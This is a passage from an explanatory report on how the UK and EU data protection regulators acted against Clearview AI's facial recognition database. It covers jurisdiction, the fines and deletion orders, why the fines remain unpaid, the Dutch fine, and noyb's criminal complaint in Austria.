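The easiest case is a private bank in London that uses Clearview to investigate suspected fraudsters. The case is hypothetical because Clearview decided in May 2020 to deactivate users who did not work for government agencies or their contractors. The UK GDPR covers the bank because it is established in the UK. It also covers Clearview, because the bank monitors people and, in the Upper Tribunal's view, Clearview does too. The exclusion would not help Clearview even on its own reading, because a bank investigating people who defraud it is not performing a state function. If the bank only wanted to confirm a customer's identity, the First-tier Tribunal would probably not call that monitoring, and the ICO would have to show that Clearview monitored people itself or offered services within the meaning of Article 3(2).

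Unlike the bank, a British police force is subject to separate rules, in Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, when it uses data for law enforcement. Those rules replace the UK GDPR for the police, but not necessarily for a private supplier. The First-tier Tribunal left open whether Clearview would be covered if it served a British force. On the Upper Tribunal's reading, Article 2(2)(a) seems unlikely to exclude it, because the Law Enforcement Directive shows that member states did not keep ordinary policing entirely for themselves. Work for a British intelligence agency would come closer to the exclusion, because member states did keep national security entirely for themselves.

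The ICO accepts that it has no jurisdiction over an American police force. The Upper Tribunal found that it does have jurisdiction over Clearview, because the company collects and stores British faces whoever its customer is. If the Court of Appeal rejects that view, the purpose of each search will matter more. Searching for a suspect who has never left Ohio does not involve monitoring behaviour in Britain, even though the software compares the suspect's face with those of British people. Searching for a Londoner suspected of defrauding Americans may well involve it. In that case, Clearview could escape the law only if the court accepted one of its other two arguments. If the court accepted the one about foreign states, the ICO could act against Clearview for helping a London bank find the suspect, but not for helping American police find the same person with the same photographs.

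## What the five regulators ordered and whether Clearview complied

Four of the five regulators, all but Austria's, fined Clearview and told it to delete the data of everyone in their country. Clearview contested the British decision in court but, according to noyb, did not challenge the EU decisions, so those stand whatever the Court of Appeal in London decides about the UK GDPR.

### The five decisions

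| Country | Decided | Announced | Fine | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | May 2022 | 23 May 2022 | £7,552,800 | Delete UK residents' data and stop processing it |
| France | 17 October 2022 | 20 October 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting data on people in France without a legal ground, and delete what it has |
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | 9 March 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and processing data on people in Italy, delete it, and appoint an EU representative |
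| Greece | 13 July 2022 | 14 July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting data in Greece, delete it, and answer the complainant's access request |
| Austria | 10 May 2023 | 10 May 2023 | None | Delete the complainant's data and appoint an EU representative |

Some accounts give the date of a decision and others the date of its announcement. Hermes Center's article for EDRi dates the Italian fine to 9 March 2022, a month after the Garante decided on it. noyb mistakenly placed the Greek decision in June 2022. DataGuidance's *Greece* (2022) reports that the regulator issued it on 13 July and published it the next day.

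The chair of France's regulator, the CNIL, ordered Clearview on 26 November 2021 to comply within two months. Clearview did not answer the order or two reminders, so in October 2022 the CNIL's sanctions committee fined it. The committee also gave it another two months to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that. In April 2023 the committee charged Clearview €5.2 million, equal to 52 days of the penalty, because the company had sent no proof of compliance, as the EDPB records.

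Three regulators each fined Clearview €20 million, which was almost certainly the most they could impose. The GDPR caps fines for the most serious breaches at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for a company with a turnover above €500 million. Clearview never told the CNIL its turnover, but the CNIL noted press reports that valued the whole company at €130 million in early 2021. The ICO proposed a fine of just over £17 million in November 2021, according to Privacy International, and then imposed less than half of that.

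The Austrian order protected only the man who had complained. noyb appealed in June 2023, seeking a ban on Clearview's processing. The regulator argued that the complainant had no right to a ban. Austria's Federal Administrative Court paused the case in April 2024 to wait for the EU's Court of Justice to rule in another case. On 31 January 2025, the Austrian court upheld noyb's appeal and told the regulator to decide again on the ban. The regulator had not made a new decision by 17 February 2025, the date of the last entry in noyb's log of the case.

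A regulator can fine a company for misusing one person's data, but the EDPB's summary of the Austrian decision gives no reason why the Austrian regulator didn't fine Clearview.

### How far the complaints caused the decisions

The groups can most clearly take credit for the Greek and Austrian decisions, because the Hellenic Data Protection Authority and its Austrian counterpart were both acting on the groups' complaints.

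When Privacy International complained to France's regulator, the CNIL, in 2021, the CNIL already had complaints from individuals. Its chair had ordered an investigation in August 2020, and Clearview had answered a questionnaire that November. The CNIL's decision mentions Privacy International's complaint in one line of its chronology and does not attribute any particular finding to it. The findings on access and erasure rest on individuals' complaints. The finding that Clearview had no legal ground is closer to what Privacy International had argued, but the CNIL had asked the company about this before the complaint.

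The ICO had been investigating for ten months when Privacy International sent its submission. The ICO announced its provisional fine six months later, but the timing doesn't show whether the submission made a difference. The Italian case was also already under way when Hermes Center wrote to the Garante.

The Netherlands offers a comparison, since the groups did not file there. The Dutch regulator opened an investigation on its own initiative and also received several complaints about people's rights, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. It imposed the largest fine of all, €30.5 million, which suggests that a regulator could fine Clearview without a campaign group's complaint. The comparison is rough because by 2024 the Dutch regulator could read the other regulators' decisions, including the two that the groups had clearly brought about.

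The British, French and Italian regulators would therefore probably have acted against Clearview anyway, though perhaps later or on narrower grounds. The Greek and Austrian regulators would have been much less likely to issue their decisions when they did.

### How far the regulators worked together

The groups had asked for coordinated action, but the regulators issued five separate decisions, the first and last 15 months apart. The regulators did share evidence. The CNIL needed help because Clearview had answered its questionnaire only "very partially" and then stopped answering. It received information from its European counterparts under Article 61 of the GDPR, which requires regulators to assist one another. Much of the CNIL's description of how the software collects and matches faces comes from that exchange.

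Each order was national in scope. Suppose a photograph shows two colleagues, one living in Milan and the other in Vienna. The Garante has ordered Clearview to delete the first colleague's data. No regulator has ordered it to delete the second colleague's, unless he is noyb's complainant, even though the same law protects both and the Austrian regulator's reasoning would apply equally to him.

Since then the regulators have also been consulting one another about how to collect the money. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) reports a Greek official as saying that "if someone figures out a way", the Greek authority would want to know.

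### Why the fines remain unpaid

Clearview had not paid any of the EU fines by April 2025, according to an investigation by Solomon and the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia. The Greek authority told Solomon that it could not collect its fine. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reported that month that Guido Scorza, an Italian commissioner, was still looking for a way to collect Italy's fine. In October 2025 noyb said that Clearview was still ignoring the EU authorities. Clearview is, however, contesting the British fine in court.

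A state usually collects an unpaid fine from company assets within its reach, such as a bank account, an office or money owed by local customers. Clearview appears to have no offices or assets in the EU. In Greece, the tax authority normally collects such fines, but the regulator said it could not even register this one for collection because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe.

Greece and Italy have also struggled to deliver their decisions. The Greek regulator sent its decision through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, where Clearview lists its legal address. Nobody from the company came to collect it, according to a consular document from September 2024. Italy tried through its own New York consulate and got no reply. Italy's state lawyers then recommended hiring an American law firm. Scorza said he was working with the Federal Trade Commission, the American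 consumer protection agency, to give Clearview official notice. He thought an American judge might then order the company to cooperate.

Scorza's hope seems optimistic. According to a 2021 study for the European Data Protection Board, which Solomon cites, many countries, including the United States, do not treat foreign administrative penalties as binding. The study classed GDPR fines as public law matters, which states generally do not enforce for one another without a treaty, and the United States has no such treaty with countries like Greece. Proper notification would remove one objection, but an American court would still need a reason to enforce the fine.

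The French case also suggests that getting letters to Clearview is not the main problem. The CNIL summoned Clearview to its October 2022 hearing by a letter that someone signed for on 20 September. Clearview did not attend, and it later sent no proof that it had obeyed the resulting order. Clearview never appointed an EU representative, but even that would have given the regulators only a contact, not necessarily any assets to seize.

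American claimants have had more success. In June 2024 Clearview settled a group of privacy lawsuits in Illinois without admitting liability, and attorneys estimated the deal could be worth more than $50 million, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). These claimants sued in Clearview's own country, so they did not need one country to enforce another's penalties.

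noyb's statement that Clearview "is simply ignoring the EU authorities" describes its conduct after the decisions better than its conduct before them. The company filed a defence in Italy, gave the CNIL a partial answer in 2020, and made two submissions in Austria, in December 2021 and April 2022. Greece is the exception, since the authorities there say that Clearview never responded at any stage.

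The Greek regulator did not expect Clearview to pay, according to one official, who called the fine "the strategy of name and shame". The regulator had considered a formal reprimand, two sources told Solomon, but chose the maximum fine for its symbolic weight. The CNIL also published its decision, partly to let people know that the database existed, but decided to remove Clearview's name from the published version after two years.

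### What Clearview has deleted

Regulators know whether they have received a payment from Clearview, but they cannot easily check what data it keeps on a server in Virginia. The CNIL established only that Clearview sent no proof of compliance. noyb and Solomon go further and say that the company has ignored the orders, although Solomon writes only that it "appears" not to have deleted European data.

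The best evidence that Clearview has not complied comes from the company itself. Hoan Ton-That, its chief executive at the time of the complaints, said that nobody could tell from a public photograph whether a person was a French citizen, and that "it is impossible to delete data from French residents". If Clearview believes it cannot identify the people an order covers, it has presumably not deleted their data. The explanation has some merit, and the British First-tier Tribunal accepted a similar point about UK residents, but it does not excuse doing nothing. Some photographs carry location data, and many come from websites plainly aimed at people in one country, so Clearview could at least have started with those.

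Deleting one known person's data is easier, because Clearview can search for that person's face. Clearview told Hamburg's regulator that it had deleted certain data. Solomon thinks this contradicts the company's claim to be outside European law, although a company can comply with a small request without accepting that it has to. It is unclear whether Clearview obeyed the Austrian regulator's order to delete the complainant's data. The regulator was still asking in February 2025, 21 months after giving the order. Keeping him out of the database would be harder than deleting his data once, because the program would have to recognise his face in new photographs to skip them.

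Meanwhile, Clearview's database kept growing. It held more than 3 billion images at the time of the complaints and more than 10 billion by March 2022, according to noyb's *€ 20 Mio Fine for Clearview AI in Italy* (2022). The CNIL counted over 20 billion in October 2022, and the Austrian regulator over 30 billion in May 2023. Fortune (2024) reported 50 billion in September 2024, and by October 2025 Clearview claimed more than 60 billion, about 20 times the figure in the complaints.

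These totals come largely from Clearview, which has a commercial reason to advertise a large database. noyb reported in March 2022 that Clearview was aiming for 100 billion images within a year, a target it missed. The totals do not show how many of the new photographs are of Europeans. But Clearview says it cannot tell Europeans apart from anyone else when it scrapes, so given how much the database has grown, it has almost certainly added more photographs of them since the regulators told it to stop.

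### The Dutch fine and the €100 million total

News reports often say that European regulators have fined Clearview about €100 million, and Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) puts the total at nearly that much. The fines add up to €95.7 million: €20 million each from France, Italy and Greece, a further €5.2 million from France, and €30.5 million from the Netherlands. Almost a third of the total comes from the Netherlands, where the groups had not filed. The total excludes the British fine.

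The Dutch regulator made its decision on 16 May 2024 and announced it on 3 September, according to the law firm Hunton. It also issued four orders to end the continuing breaches, with penalties of up to €5.1 million if Clearview disobeyed. If the regulator charged those in full, the total would be slightly more than €100 million.

Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable. Its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, said that the company "does not have any customers in the Netherlands or the EU". This is consistent with what Clearview said in 2021. Solomon also found that people in the EU could apparently reach the tool only through a VPN, which hides a user's location. But the regulators based their jurisdiction mainly on monitoring, not on whether Clearview had European customers. Clearview did not file a formal objection with the Dutch regulator, and Computable (2024) reported that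 it therefore lost the right to appeal.

The Dutch regulator has tried to put pressure on people it can reach more easily than the company itself. It warned Dutch organisations that they could face large penalties for using Clearview. If Clearview really has no customers in the Netherlands, the warning can only deter future ones. The regulator also began examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. It has said very little about this since, and when Solomon asked for documents about its dealings with Clearview, it replied that even the file names would reveal too much.

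### noyb's criminal complaint

On 28 October 2025 noyb asked Austrian prosecutors to pursue Clearview and its managers. Article 84 of the GDPR lets member states set penalties in addition to the regulators' fines, and section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act makes certain breaches a crime. In February 2025, when the Austrian regulator reopened the question of a ban, noyb had already urged it to look into a criminal offence.

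The fines fall on Clearview, which has nothing to seize in Europe. A criminal case could also reach its executives, who could be held personally liable and even imprisoned under noyb's reading of section 63. Prosecutors can also use procedures that work across the EU. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, pointed out that "we even run cross-border criminal procedures for stolen bikes".

The case is harder than the comparison with bicycles suggests, because EU-wide procedures help when a suspect is in the EU, and Clearview's managers work in the United States. noyb says that they would be at risk "in particular if traveling to Europe", so the most likely effect of a successful prosecution is that some of them would avoid Europe. Prosecutors would also have to prove what particular managers did, whereas the regulators made their findings against the company. Ton-That is no longer chief executive, which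 may complicate this.

As of early December 2026, there seems to have been no public announcement that the prosecutors had charged anyone or dropped the case.
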